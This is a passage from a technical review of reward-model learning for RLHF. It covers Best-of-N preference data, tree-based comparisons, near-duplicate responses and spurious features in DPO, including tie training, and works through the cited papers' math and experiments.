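r(u) = ln( N u^(N−1) / 1 ) = ln N + (N − 1) ln u

The constant ln N cancels in any comparison, so the odds that a response with rank 0.8 beats one with rank 0.4 are (0.8/0.4)^(N−1). This is 2 to 1 for N = 2 and 128 to 1 for N = 8. For the same two responses, the fitted model therefore predicts that the higher-ranked one is preferred with probability 0.67 when N = 2 and 0.99 when N = 8.

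The formula depends on true utility only through the rank, so the best response could become a hundred times more valuable without any change in its score. N determines the unit of the utility scale here, whereas under Bradley–Terry noise the comparisons do. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of responses, the learned reward still ranks them in the same order as the true utility.

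A faultless judge still produces uncertain preferences, because the fresh draw is sometimes better than the best of the N candidates. All N + 1 draws are equally likely to be the best, so this happens 1 time in N + 1, or 33% of the time for N = 2 and 11% for N = 8. A reward model with a perfect ranking would have a held-out accuracy of 67% on the N = 2 dataset and 89% on the N = 8 dataset. Comparing accuracies across datasets built with different N is therefore misleading.

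The formula also spreads out scores at the bottom of the scale and compresses them at the top. For N = 2, the model assigns probability 0.67 to a response at rank 0.2 being preferred to one at rank 0.1, but only 0.53 to rank 0.9 being preferred to rank 0.8. The second comparison matters more if the developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several good responses. Drawing the rejected response as the worst of a second, separate set of N removes the asymmetry. The score becomes (N − 1) ln(u/(1 − u)), and both probabilities are 0.69 for N = 2.

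### When both responses come from the same N

Developers rarely sample a new response to pair with the best of N candidates. They usually pair the best with one of the other N − 1, chosen at random (Best-vs-Random), or with the worst (Best-vs-Worst). The better response therefore wins every comparison. No finite scores fit these preferences, as with any noiseless preferences, so the scores a learner reaches in practice depend on its restrictions and on when training stops.

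Pukdee and colleagues show that the independent versions are still a useful guide when N is large. For a learner whose scores can't exceed a fixed bound, they compare the population optimum on Best-vs-Random data with the optimum on independent draws. The average squared difference between the two sets of gaps is at most a constant divided by N − 1. This is because a fresh draw beats the best of N less often as N grows, so the two datasets become harder to tell apart.

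For Best-vs-Worst, the difference shrinks faster in theory, in proportion to ρ^N for some ρ below 1. But in the proof, ρ is at least 1 minus the probability of generating the single best response. If that probability is one in a thousand, ρ is at least 0.999, so ρ^16 is still at least 0.98. Individual responses from a language model are usually far less likely than that, so this result is of little use for realistic values of N.

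### Wider gaps and fewer comparisons in the middle

A larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because it concentrates the comparisons on a few responses. Both effects occur with the three responses used earlier, with true utilities 0, 1 and 2, if the language model generates each equally often. Connectivity would be 3 if all pairs were equally common.

| Rejected response | N | Learned gap, 1 over 0 | Learned gap, 2 over 1 | Connectivity |
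|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 2 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 2.4 |
| Fresh draw | 8 | 5.54 | 3.21 | 1.6 |
| Worst of a separate N | 2 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 2.6 |
| Worst of a separate N | 8 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 0.3 |

In the last row, 93% of the comparisons are between the best response and the worst, so the data give little information about where the middle one ranks. With a fresh draw, the comparisons instead approach a star, in which the best response is compared with each of the others. Pukdee and colleagues give a lower bound on connectivity that shrinks exponentially with N, but connectivity can fall much less than the bound does. If all responses are equally likely in generation and testing, and each has a separate score, a star has half the connectivity of evenly spread comparisons, however many responses there are.

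The paper combines the two effects in a bound on accuracy. The error term is proportional to 1/(N² λ), where λ is connectivity, and it shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The bound implies that N should be large when labels are scarce and small when they are cheap.

The bound supports the first half of the rule less well than it seems to. It requires a learner whose scores can reach the target, and the target's gaps grow with N, which increases the factor 1/c from the earlier theorem. To allow the gap between ranks 0.8 and 0.4 alone, this factor must be at least 4.5 for N = 2, 130 for N = 8 and about 33,000 for N = 16, while N² grows only 64-fold from N = 2 to N = 16. The case for a large N therefore rests mainly on experiments.

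### What the Best-of-N experiments found

The artificial experiment reused the team's earlier problem with 16 items, with fresh draws for the rejected responses. With few comparisons, a larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8.

Pukdee and colleagues attribute the reversal to lost connectivity, but model misspecification may be another cause. The true score in this experiment is a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, and the trained network has the same architecture. If the network also computes its scores as cosines, the gap between any two of its scores can't exceed 2. The gap between the best and worst of the 16 items should be 3.4 for N = 2 and 21 for N = 8, so the model would be misspecified in both cases, and much more so for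 N = 8.

The reversal did not appear on real text. This experiment again used a linear layer trained on top of the frozen Llama model, but this time Llama also wrote the responses, to UltraFeedback prompts, and Skywork-Reward-V2 judged them. With Best-vs-Random pairs, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons with N = 2. As the data grew, larger N stopped improving accuracy but did not reduce it. Best-vs-Worst did better than Best-vs-Random with few comparisons and about as well with many. Three other language models showed the same broad pattern, with more variation between runs on small datasets.

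Using N = 16 required a quarter as many recorded comparisons but twice as many generated responses, 32,768 against 16,384. It also requires more judgements. Finding the best of 16 responses through a knockout tournament takes 15 pairwise judgements, one for each match. Pukdee and colleagues give an upper limit of log₂ N, rounded up, which would be four for N = 16, but four is the number of rounds in the tournament. At 15 judgements per prompt, the smaller dataset takes 30,720 judgements against 8,192 for the larger one, and a developer who collected all 30,720 could train on every one. So a large N saves human effort only if people can spot the best of many candidates quickly, as they perhaps can with images.

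### Changing what the language model generates

The odds of 2 to 1 between ranks 0.8 and 0.4 depend on the other responses the language model generates. If the developer samples the responses between these two twice as often as before, the ranks become 0.86 and 0.29, and the odds for N = 2 rise to 3 to 1, although neither response has changed. Pukdee and colleagues call the probability of generating a response between two others the "between mass" of that pair, and recommend putting it where the reward model's accuracy matters most. For safety, this means generating many mediocre responses, which fall between the harmful and the acceptable ones.

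They tested this with 512 Best-vs-Random comparisons per dataset and N = 4, making responses in a chosen band of quality more or less common. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, accuracy rose most when they added low-scoring responses and fell clearly when they added high-scoring ones, as predicted. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the advice was to generate many nearly correct solutions, yet accuracy improved when they removed responses from the middle of the range. Their explanation is that the language model was already strong, so even its middling answers scored about as high as the correct answers in the test. This is plausible, but they needed the results and the score distributions to arrive at it. To use the principle in advance, a developer would have to know where the test responses fall in the model's own range of quality.

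### Errors along a path of comparisons

Best-of-N recipes determine which candidate enters the dataset, but there is also the choice of whether to reuse responses across comparisons. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study this choice in *Reward Generalization in RLHF* using what they call an induced Bayesian network, a graph with a point for every possible response and two kinds of link. Preference links join responses that a rater has compared. Inductive-bias links join responses that a pretrained model tends to score alike before it sees any comparisons, for example because they mean similar things.

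In this model, a rater reports a number equal to the true gap between two responses plus logistic noise. If the noise has scale 1, its variance is π²/3, or about 3.3, so one judgement estimates the gap with a standard error of 1.8. Suppose nobody has compared A with E, but raters have compared A with B, B with C, C with D and D with E, once each. The sum of the four reported gaps estimates the gap between A and E. If the errors are independent, their variances also add, giving a variance of 13.2 and a standard error of 3.6, twice that of a direct judgement. Averaging the estimates from four separate paths of this length would reduce the standard error to 1.8.

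Qiu and colleagues define the distance between two responses as the variance of such an inference, and use it as a stand-in for the reward model's uncertainty. The distance is small when the paths connecting the two responses are short or numerous. Real raters mostly give a binary label or a grade on a short scale, which carries less information than a number. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their model fits better as the scale gets finer.

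Developers usually collect preference data by generating every response separately. Qiu and colleagues call this method chain-based, because each response is a single unbranched chain of text. In a tree-based dataset, the language model writes responses that share openings. A tree with three branches at each of three levels has 39 pieces of text, which combine into 27 full responses and 351 possible pairs. Making 351 comparisons with two separate responses for each would require 702 responses.

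The definitions suggest why the tree should help. A separately written response is compared only once, so every path from it to the rest of the data soon has to use an inductive-bias link, and the data can't correct an error in that link. Responses in a tree are each compared with many others, which creates many short paths. When two responses differ only in their last piece, the rater also has only that difference to judge. But 27 related responses are less varied than 702 separate ones, so the reward model has to generalise further to anything outside the tree.

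According to the theory, trees reduce the uncertainty by a factor of up to order log n / log log n for a dataset of n comparisons. Ignoring the unknown constant, this is about 4 for 10,000 comparisons and about 5 for a million, so the advantage barely grows with more data. The result also assumes that a fully trained reward model draws nearly optimal inferences from the network.

In experiments on three language tasks, the tree-based method won an average of 65% of comparisons against the baselines, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.62 under the Bradley–Terry model. This is a useful gain for a method that needs less annotated data and doesn't change the training procedure. But a win rate measures the quality of the outcome, so it can't confirm that lower uncertainty caused the gain, or that uncertainty fell by the predicted factor.

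### Near-copies

Tree-based data contain many nearly identical responses, and so do ordinary datasets when a language model generates the same answer repeatedly. These duplicates change how much weight each pair gets, which affects the population optimum only when no set of scores can reproduce all the preferences.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three responses and three groups of raters. One group, with 40% of the raters, ranks the responses A > B > C. The other two groups, with 30% each, rank them B > C > A and C > A > B. Each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities of 4.6, 2.3 and 0 for its first, second and third choices. The win rates averaged over the groups form a cycle.

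| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Total after copying C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

When all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores follow the order of the totals, so A ranks first. Adding an exact copy of C moves B into first place. B does better against C than A does, so the copy adds 0.64 to B's total and only 0.45 to A's. The ranking changes even though the raters' preferences are the same and the copy adds no new information about A or B.

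The scores change only slightly. Without a penalty on large scores, the fitted gap between A and B goes from 0.12 in A's favour to 0.10 in B's. The model's predicted probability that A beats B falls from 53% to 48%, while the true probability stays at 64%. But a system that always picks the highest-scoring response would switch entirely from A to B.

Merging exact copies before training solves this case. It doesn't work for near-copies, because any merging rule needs a cut-off, and a tiny change in a response could move it across. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for a form of continuity, in which adding a response close enough to an existing one changes every fitted score arbitrarily little. They prove that the standard fit, with a penalty on large scores, lacks this property.

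Their remedy is to weight responses by how unusual they are. Each response is a point in a feature space, and its weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In a unit square with responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The remaining 0.42 is split between the original, with 0.025, and the copy, with 0.395. In the example with the cycle, the two copies of C would together have the weight that C had alone, which puts A first again.

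Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit passes the continuity test if raters value similar responses similarly and the dataset gives the true win rate for every pair. The weighting makes the result stable, but not necessarily right. A was first only because the original dataset contained each response once, and when the majority preferences form a cycle, no order satisfies all of them. With the weights, the result no longer depends on how often the language model wrote a response, but it does depend on how the developer measures distance and where the space ends, which are also arbitrary choices. A bizarre answer far from all the others would get a large weight.

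They also tried both methods on text. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food, then simulated three groups of raters with the same cyclic tastes. A second dataset added a fourth category, restaurants, which is nearly a copy of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. A neural network trained in the standard way gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art on the second, as the example predicts. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed between datasets. This is a useful check because each response appeared in only one comparison and the simulated raters were not built to follow a Bradley–Terry model. But the team designed the categories and tastes to produce the failure, and they say the study doesn't show how common harmful near-copies are in real datasets.

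## A linear reward with causal and spurious features

Most of the learners so far gave each response its own score. A linear reward instead adds up weighted features, so learning from one pair changes the score of every response that shares those features. This lets it score responses that nobody has compared, but it may also learn to reward spurious features such as length, and then rank responses incorrectly on data where long answers are no more accurate than short ones.

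Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this problem for a linear model trained with DPO. They conclude that the model almost always gives weight to spurious features, even with unlimited data, and they propose adding ties to the training data to reduce that weight. Their algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on how the raters produced the labels, and it does not hold when the raters ignore the spurious features.

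### The small-margin approximation

Moya and colleagues split the features of a response into a causal part, which determines its true utility, and a spurious part, which doesn't. They assume that changing the spurious features while holding the causal ones fixed leaves human preferences unchanged. The language model is log-linear, meaning that the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. If θ is the change in the weights since the reference model and d is the feature difference, the DPO loss is

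loss = average of −log σ(β θ · d)

This is again logistic regression on differences. An ordinary linear reward model is the case with β = 1 and reference weights of zero, so the results apply to it too.

Logistic regression usually has no closed-form solution. Moya and colleagues therefore assume that margins are small and replace the logistic function with a straight line, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4. The error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. The slope of the loss then becomes

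−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ

where μ is the average of d and Σ is its second-moment matrix, which contains the average product of every two entries of d. Setting the slope to zero gives the equilibrium:

Σθ = (2/β) μ

Training starts at θ = 0, so the first step follows μ and can put weight on spurious features. As the weights grow, the second term counteracts them, most strongly when features that vary together both have weight, because the model then counts the same evidence twice. The question is whether this correction removes the spurious weight added by the first steps.

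### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Take one causal and one spurious feature. Let both second moments be 1, the average product 0.8 and β = 2. The equilibrium conditions are

θ_c + 0.8 θ_s = μ_c

0.8 θ_c + θ_s = μ_s

and their solution is θ_c = (μ_c − 0.8 μ_s)/0.36 and θ_s = (μ_s − 0.8 μ_c)/0.36.

| Mean difference, causal | Mean difference, spurious | Causal weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
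| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0 |

Moya and colleagues distinguish two channels. The first is mean bias, in which preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average. In the top row, the mean bias is 0.1, and the model gives the spurious feature as much weight as the causal one.

They call the other channel correlation leakage and describe it as weight meant for causal features leaking into spurious ones. In the second row, preferred and rejected responses have the same average amount of the spurious feature, yet its weight is −0.22. The two features rise together, so if the raters cared only about the causal feature, preferred responses would also have more of the spurious one. They don't, and the model fits this by penalising the spurious feature. If that feature were length, the model would score the shorter of two equally accurate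 answers higher.

With several features of each kind, the solution can be written as

θ_s = (2/β) T⁻¹ (μ_s − Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ μ_c)

Here Σ_cc is the block of Σ for causal features with each other, and Σ_sc is the block for spurious features with causal features. T is the second-moment matrix of the spurious differences after subtracting the part that the causal differences linearly predict. The spurious weights are zero exactly when the bracket is zero, that is, when the average spurious difference equals the value linearly predicted from the average causal difference.

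Moya and colleagues' main theorem is that the spurious weights are "generically" nonzero if there is mean bias or correlation. In a footnote, they define "generically" to mean that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a problem drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. The third row of the table is one of these exceptions.

### Why a rater who ignores the spurious feature is an exception

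Suppose a Bradley–Terry rater values the causal feature at 0.2 per unit and ignores the spurious one. Show the rater two responses in random order, and let x be the features of the first minus those of the second. The first wins with probability σ(0.2 x_c). The feature difference d is x if the first response wins and −x if it loses, so its average is

average of x · (2σ(0.2 x_c) − 1) ≈ 0.1 · average of x · x_c = 0.1 · (1, 0.8) = (0.1, 0.08)

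Reversing the sign of x doesn't change any of the products in Σ, so this rater produces the third row of the table, with learned weights (0.1, 0). Multiplying the causal weight by β gives 0.2 per unit, which is the rater's own value. The correlation creates a mean bias of 0.08, but the correction for double counting cancels it exactly.

The result also holds when margins are large. With unlimited data, training recovers a Bradley–Terry rater's preferences exactly, and if Σ is invertible, only the rater's own weights reproduce those preferences. So if such a rater ignores the spurious features and the model's inputs include all the causal ones, the population optimum puts no weight on the spurious features, however strong the correlation, unless it is perfect.

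Mean differences drawn at random would almost never satisfy this condition, but those produced by raters who ignore spurious features always do, and the paper's invariance assumption describes such raters. The team claimed when presenting the work online that the spurious weight would appear even if the preference data perfectly matched the responses' real quality. That isn't true of a Bradley–Terry rater whose causal features are all visible. Moya and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't require a Bradley–Terry rater because it depends only on the statistics of the feature differences. But the rater helps to determine those statistics, so we can't choose μ freely and also assume that the rater ignores the spurious features.

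### What brings the spurious weight back

The simplest cause is that the spurious feature helps predict the label even when the causal features are known. For example, raters may like long answers. If the rater in the example also valued the spurious feature at 0.05 per unit, the learned weights would be (0.1, 0.025), which accurately reflect the rater's preferences.

A less obvious cause of weight on the spurious feature is a causal feature missing from the model's inputs. Suppose the rater also values a second causal feature at 0.2 per unit, which is uncorrelated with the first but has a correlation of 0.3 with the spurious one. If the model's inputs omit this second causal feature, the mean differences become (0.1, 0.11) and the weights (0.033, 0.083), so the spurious feature gets more weight than the first causal one. The rater doesn't care about the spurious feature. It gets weight because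 it is the best available evidence of the missing feature, so using it improves predictions on the training distribution.

Regularisation has a similar effect even when no information is missing. A ridge penalty of 0.25 times the sum of the squared weights adds 0.5 to each diagonal entry of Σ. For mean differences of (0.1, 0.08), this changes the weights from (0.1, 0) to (0.053, 0.025). The penalty favours splitting the weight between two correlated features because the squares of two small weights add up to less than the square of one large weight.

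Stopping training early has the same effect. When two features are correlated, gradient descent learns their total weight faster than it learns how to divide that weight between them, nine times faster in this example. The spurious weight peaks at 0.034, when the causal weight is 0.058, then falls towards zero as the causal weight approaches 0.1. A developer who stops near the peak gets a reward model that relies substantially on the spurious feature, even though no rater cared about it.

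If the correlation is perfect, the data can't separate the two features. Moya and colleagues give a five-item example in which one causal feature, worth 0.1 to the rater, has the same value as the spurious feature for every item. Training from zero gives each a weight of 0.05, and more comparisons wouldn't change that. A tie between any two of these items would shrink both weights equally, so it couldn't remove the spurious one and keep the causal one. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes Σ is invertible.

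A nearly perfect correlation between the features makes the spurious weight hard to estimate precisely from a finite sample. In the two-feature example, the standard error of that weight is 1/√(0.36n), or 0.017 with 10,000 comparisons. If the correlation were 0.99, the standard error would be 0.07, not far below the correct causal weight of 0.1. More data of the same kind would fix this error, but it might take a lot.

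### How Moya and colleagues generated their comparisons

In their first appendix on experiments, Moya and colleagues describe linear data with five causal and five spurious features. They say the spurious features do not affect utility, but the labels follow a Bradley–Terry rule in which preferences "depend on the full feature difference", including the spurious part. A model trained on such labels should give weight to the spurious features because the simulated rater does.

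They also ran a separate test with three versions of the data.

| Version | How the comparisons arise | Spurious weights expected with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| No rater | Feature differences drawn from a Gaussian with a chosen mean | Nonzero for almost any choice of mean |
| Causal-only rater | Correlated features, labels depend on causal features alone | Zero |
| Full rater | Independent features, labels depend on both kinds | The rater's own spurious weights |

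The first version implicitly defines a rater. If the feature differences are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C, then a difference d is e^(2μ·C⁻¹d) times as likely as −d. These are exactly the odds that a Bradley–Terry rater with weights 2C⁻¹μ would produce. For the second row of the earlier table, that rater's weights are about 0.57 on the causal feature and −0.46 on the spurious one. Choosing the mean at random therefore almost certainly gives a rater with a nonzero weight on the spurious feature.

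In this version, training ended close to the predicted weights. With the full rater, margins were too large for the approximation, and the plain formula gave weights that were too small. Moya and colleagues restored the agreement by multiplying the formula by ¼, the curvature of the loss at zero margin, and dividing by the average curvature. For Gaussian differences and a Bradley–Terry rater, the correction is exact and recovers the rater's weights. The agreement supports the formula, but it can't show that models learn spurious preferences their raters lack.

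The causal-only rater is the version that could show this. The spurious weights first overshot the formula's prediction, then drifted downward, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the approximation. Unfinished training could also explain the gap, because the approximation itself predicts that the spurious weights will rise and then slowly fall for this rater. At their learning rate of 0.005 and β of 0.5, 15,000 steps would multiply the slowest-shrinking part of the error by e^(−4.7λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If λ were 0.2, as in the two-feature example, 39% of that part would remain.

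### What happens when the correlation changes

Spurious weight does no harm while the training correlation lasts. Suppose the spurious mean difference changes from μ_s in training to μ_s′ in deployment and the causal one stays the same. To a first approximation, the average log probability that the model gives to the correct labels changes by

(β/2) θ_s · (μ_s′ − μ_s)

With weights of (0.056, 0.056), reversing the spurious mean from 0.1 to −0.1 lowers the average margin by 0.011, half of its original value of 0.022.

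The effect is easier to see in accuracy. Suppose the feature differences are Gaussian, and count a prediction as correct if it picks the response with more of the causal feature. Equal weights give an accuracy of 90% at the training correlation of 0.8, 75% if the features become independent, and 60% if the correlation reverses to −0.8. Accuracy falls under independence because the spurious feature adds noise to every score, even though it doesn't favour the wrong response on average.

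Moya and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let J be the average log probability that a model gives to the labels in deployment. The shortfall of the trained model, compared with the best weights for deployment, is with probability 1 − δ at most

[J(best weights for deployment) − J(weights from unlimited training data)] + GΓ + κΓ²/2

Γ = 2β √(2(k + log(1/δ))/n) + B√λ

Here k is the number of features, n the number of comparisons, B a limit on the size of the weights and λ the ridge penalty. G measures how steep the deployment loss is at the trained weights, and κ limits how much more curved the loss can be in deployment than in training. In the paper's test with 10 features and up to 50,000 comparisons, Γ falls to 0.056. Of this, 0.010 comes from the ridge penalty and doesn't shrink with more data.

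The bracket doesn't depend on n, so Moya and colleagues call it irreducible. More comparisons from the training distribution can't reduce it, but it may already be zero. If the same Bradley–Terry rater ignores the spurious features in both training and deployment, and there is no regularisation or missing feature, the same weights are best for both.

They tested the bound on data in which each spurious feature had a correlation of 0.75 with its causal partner, and this correlation reversed in deployment. Accuracy on the training distribution grew with the sample, but accuracy after the reversal levelled off just below 50%. This result is hard to reconcile with the listed settings, according to which the labels depend only on the causal features. Under such labels, even strong regularisation would give a spurious feature at most 0.75 times the weight of its causal partner. After the reversal,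 a unit of causal difference would still raise the score by at least 1 − 0.75², or 44%, of the causal weight, and accuracy would stay above 50%. So the spurious features probably contained information about the labels that the causal features lacked, or the list of settings is incomplete.

### Tie training

Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of responses with the same causal features but different spurious ones, and to label the winner of each at random. These enter the DPO loss as ordinary comparisons. If the model has a margin m on a tie, its average loss over the two possible labels is

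−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 1.13 at a margin of 2. A wrong guess costs more than a right one saves, so the loss is lowest when the model is indifferent, and this pushes the spurious weights towards zero. The labels must be random, because always preferring, say, the longer response would add a mean bias.

Let α be the share of ordinary, strict comparisons. Ties have a mean difference of zero and add only to the spurious block of Σ. If the spurious differences are uncorrelated with one another and have a second moment of λ₀ in the strict pairs and σ² in the ties, the spurious weights shrink at least by the factor

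αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

With 75% strict pairs and a variance ratio σ²/λ₀ of 5, this is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375. With 90% strict pairs it is 0.64, so even a small share of ties has an effect if the two responses differ enough.

Moya and colleagues prove this under an additional stability assumption, which rules out ties that make the remaining spurious influence stronger. The assumption always holds when there is only one spurious feature, because the exact factor is then given by the same formula with λ₀ replaced by the variance that the causal features can't explain. In the two-feature example that variance is 0.36, so the factor is 0.18 and the weights change from (0.056, 0.056) to (0.092, 0.010). The causal weight rises towards 0.1, its value if the spurious feature didn't exist. Accuracy would be 98% at the training correlation, 97% if the features were independent and 98% if the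 correlation were reversed.

The causal weights recovered in the same way in a simulation with ten features. As the share of ties grew, the distance between the learned causal weights and those of a model trained without spurious features fell to about a fifth of its original value. Near-ties, with a causal variance of 0.1 and a spurious variance of 5, worked almost as well.

If the spurious weight is already zero, ties leave the population optimum unchanged, so a developer who adds them unnecessarily loses little beyond the effort of collecting them. In the case with the missing causal feature, ties would cut the spurious weight from 0.083 to 0.015, but that weight was helping the model account for the missing feature. The reward model would become more robust but slightly less accurate on the training distribution.

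### Neural networks and hotel recommendations

In the neural test, Moya and colleagues drew a hidden quality for each response, generated causal and spurious inputs from it, and mixed them through a fixed random network so that the learner couldn't tell them apart. Without ties, accuracy after reversing the spurious correlation stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. With 25% ties, it reached about 70%. Ties also narrowed the accuracy gap between pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality and pairs where they opposed it, from about 0.7 to 0.45, without reducing accuracy on the training distribution.

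The effect is large, partly because the shortcut predicted quality so well in this data. Each of the ten causal inputs equalled the quality plus noise as large as the variation in quality. The settings list a single shortcut input with a coefficient of 6 and noise of 0.15. If these numbers mean what they appear to, the shortcut measured quality with an error of 0.025, while the average of the ten causal inputs had an error of about 0.32. In that case, a learner trying to predict the labels should rely almost entirely on the shortcut. This is the missing-feature case, because the raters responded to quality, which the causal inputs measure only imperfectly. The test labels may also be noisy, like the training labels. If so, no scorer could exceed about 73%, and 70% is close to the best possible.

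The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, to choose between two described hotels. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined the true utility. Seven spurious fields, such as street number, building age and lobby size, followed utility with a strength of 0.99 in training. The team broke or reversed this link in the test data. They used 5,000 strict comparisons, always labelled by true utility, and 2,000 test pairs for each condition. The informative ties paired hotels of nearly equal utility and gave one hotel the best possible spurious fields and the other the worst. In the uninformative ties, these fields followed utility as usual.

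| Training data | Link as in training | Link broken | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict comparisons only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties made up 30% of the training data, or about 2,140 pairs. The paper's discussion gives α, the share of strict pairs, as 0.3, which would mean 70% ties, but the tables of settings and results both give 30% ties. In a separate sweep, accuracy after reversal rose from 64.1% without ties to 75.5% with 10% ties and 86.4% with 50%, so about half the gain came from the first 10%.

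With informative ties, the model does better when the link is reversed than when it is broken. The two-feature example has a weaker version of the same pattern. Once the spurious weight is clearly smaller than the causal weight, a reversed feature only shrinks the margins, whereas an unrelated one adds noise that can change their sign. So the model probably still had some spurious weight after tie training. The overall figure of 74.0% in the top row may be wrong, because it should lie between the 74.5% given in the same results for when the first hotel was better and the 77.8% for when the second was.

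The tie-trained models also had more data than the baseline. The team's best answer to this concern is the middle row, where the model had as many ties as in the bottom row but did 10 points worse after the reversal, so the type of tie matters as well as the amount of data. But all the evidence comes from one small model on synthetic text, where the team knew which fields were spurious. Moya and colleagues say tests on natural preference data are still needed.

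### Objections to tie training

One reader objected online that tie training seems like cheating, because it keeps the model from learning a correlation by weakening that correlation in the data. The reader asked how it would handle a more worrying correlation, between being good and looking good to a fallible judge. The team replied that ties are an especially easy change to make. A developer would collect pairs of responses that are equally good but don't look equally good, and label them at random. The team acknowledged that such pairs may be hard to find. Tie training is meant for models that generalise badly from correct labels, and it can't fix wrong labels.

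The reader then described a harder case. A developer labels the whole dataset with a quick judgement of quality, which has a correlation of 0.8 with real quality. The developer can also get a careful judgement, with a correlation of 0.95, but it shares many of the quick one's errors. Responses that tie on the careful judgement would still differ on the quick one, so training on those ties should help. The team agreed, but added that this training can't make the model better than the best judgement available. The model would put less weight on looking good at a glance, but it would still favour responses that also fool the careful judge. The reader wanted to see a real test before drawing conclusions, and the published experiments don't include one.

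An alternative is to work out which of two nearly equal responses is slightly better and train on that. The team argues that this takes more work and is riskier, because a judge with even a slight taste for a spurious feature will show it most in close calls. The labels would then add a mean bias, which random labels can't do. This is a good argument when judges are biased. If they are accurate, a small real difference in quality gives some information about the causal weights that is lost if the label is random, but this information vanishes as the responses approach equality.

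Developers could also build opposed pairs, in which the better response has less of the spurious feature. If the model's margin favours the worse response by m, an opposed pair pushes on the weights with strength σ(m), while a randomly labelled tie pushes with strength σ(m) − ½ on average. At a margin of 4, the strengths are 0.98 and 0.48. The team argued that ties nearly match opposed pairs when the spurious weight is large, but this holds only if each tie enters the data twice, once with each label. Their other two arguments are stronger. Opposed pairs require the developer to know and measure the spurious feature, while varied ties can reduce weights on features that nobody has thought of. Ties also stop pushing on the spurious weight when it reaches zero, but too many opposed pairs can make it negative.

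The team suggested letting annotators mark two responses as about equally good, and had the impression that some companies already record such ties and then discard them. A developer could also ask a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, and have annotators check the result. Neither method guarantees that the tied responses differ in the relevant spurious features. If both responses in every tied pair had the same length, for example, the ties would not reduce the reward model's reliance on length.

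### Choosing which ties to use

*Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by a team that includes three of the same authors, asks which ties to choose if a developer can train on only a few. It measures spurious reliance as the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the margin. For a linear model, adding tie j with a small weight reduces this quantity roughly in proportion to

tanh(m_j/2) · a_j

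where m_j is the current model's margin on the tie. The other factor, a_j, measures whether the push from the tie reduces the model's reliance on spurious features after the other weights have readjusted. It can have the opposite sign to the margin, so some ties make matters worse. For small weights the effects of different ties add up, and the best set of k ties is simply the k with the largest individual effects.

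Calculating a_j requires the curvature of the loss and knowledge of the spurious features, which developers usually lack. The margin is much easier to compute, because it only requires running the trained model and the reference model on both responses. *Selective Tie Learning* shows that if the spurious differences among the ties are Gaussian and have the same covariance as in the training data, up to scale, the expected effect of a tie is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), which grows with the absolute margin |m|. A tie with a margin of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. The practical rule is therefore to train on strict comparisons first, pick the ties with the largest absolute margins under the resulting model, and train again from the original starting point with those ties included.

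In a linear simulation with ten causal and ten spurious features, the predicted effects of single ties were off by 4.2% overall and had the right sign 99.8% of the time. At full weight, where the theory's guarantees no longer hold, 100 ties chosen by margin raised accuracy after a reversal as much as about 300 chosen at random. With a neural network, 500 ties chosen by margin beat 500 random ones by about 7.5 percentage points, and they beat 1,500 random ones too.

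Two tests used the same small Llama model as before. One was a version of the hotel task, and the other used pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which the safe response always won and usually had more inserted emojis. After the correlation was reversed, accuracy was as follows:

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

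On hotels, 300 chosen ties worked better than 750 random ones. The simpler margin rule did about as well there as an estimate of the full effect, and it did better on emojis, so the additional calculation didn't improve the results for these models.

In both tasks the spurious features carried information that the visible causal features lacked. Hotel utility included a fixed noise term for each hotel. Price, distance and star rating couldn't reveal this term, but the seven spurious fields partly could, because they followed utility. The number of emojis depended directly on which response was safe. In the linear simulation, too, the spurious features gave additional evidence of utility, because the core features revealed it only imperfectly. Under these conditions the population optimum puts weight on spurious features. The conditions are realistic, since real reward models never have access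 to every cause of quality.

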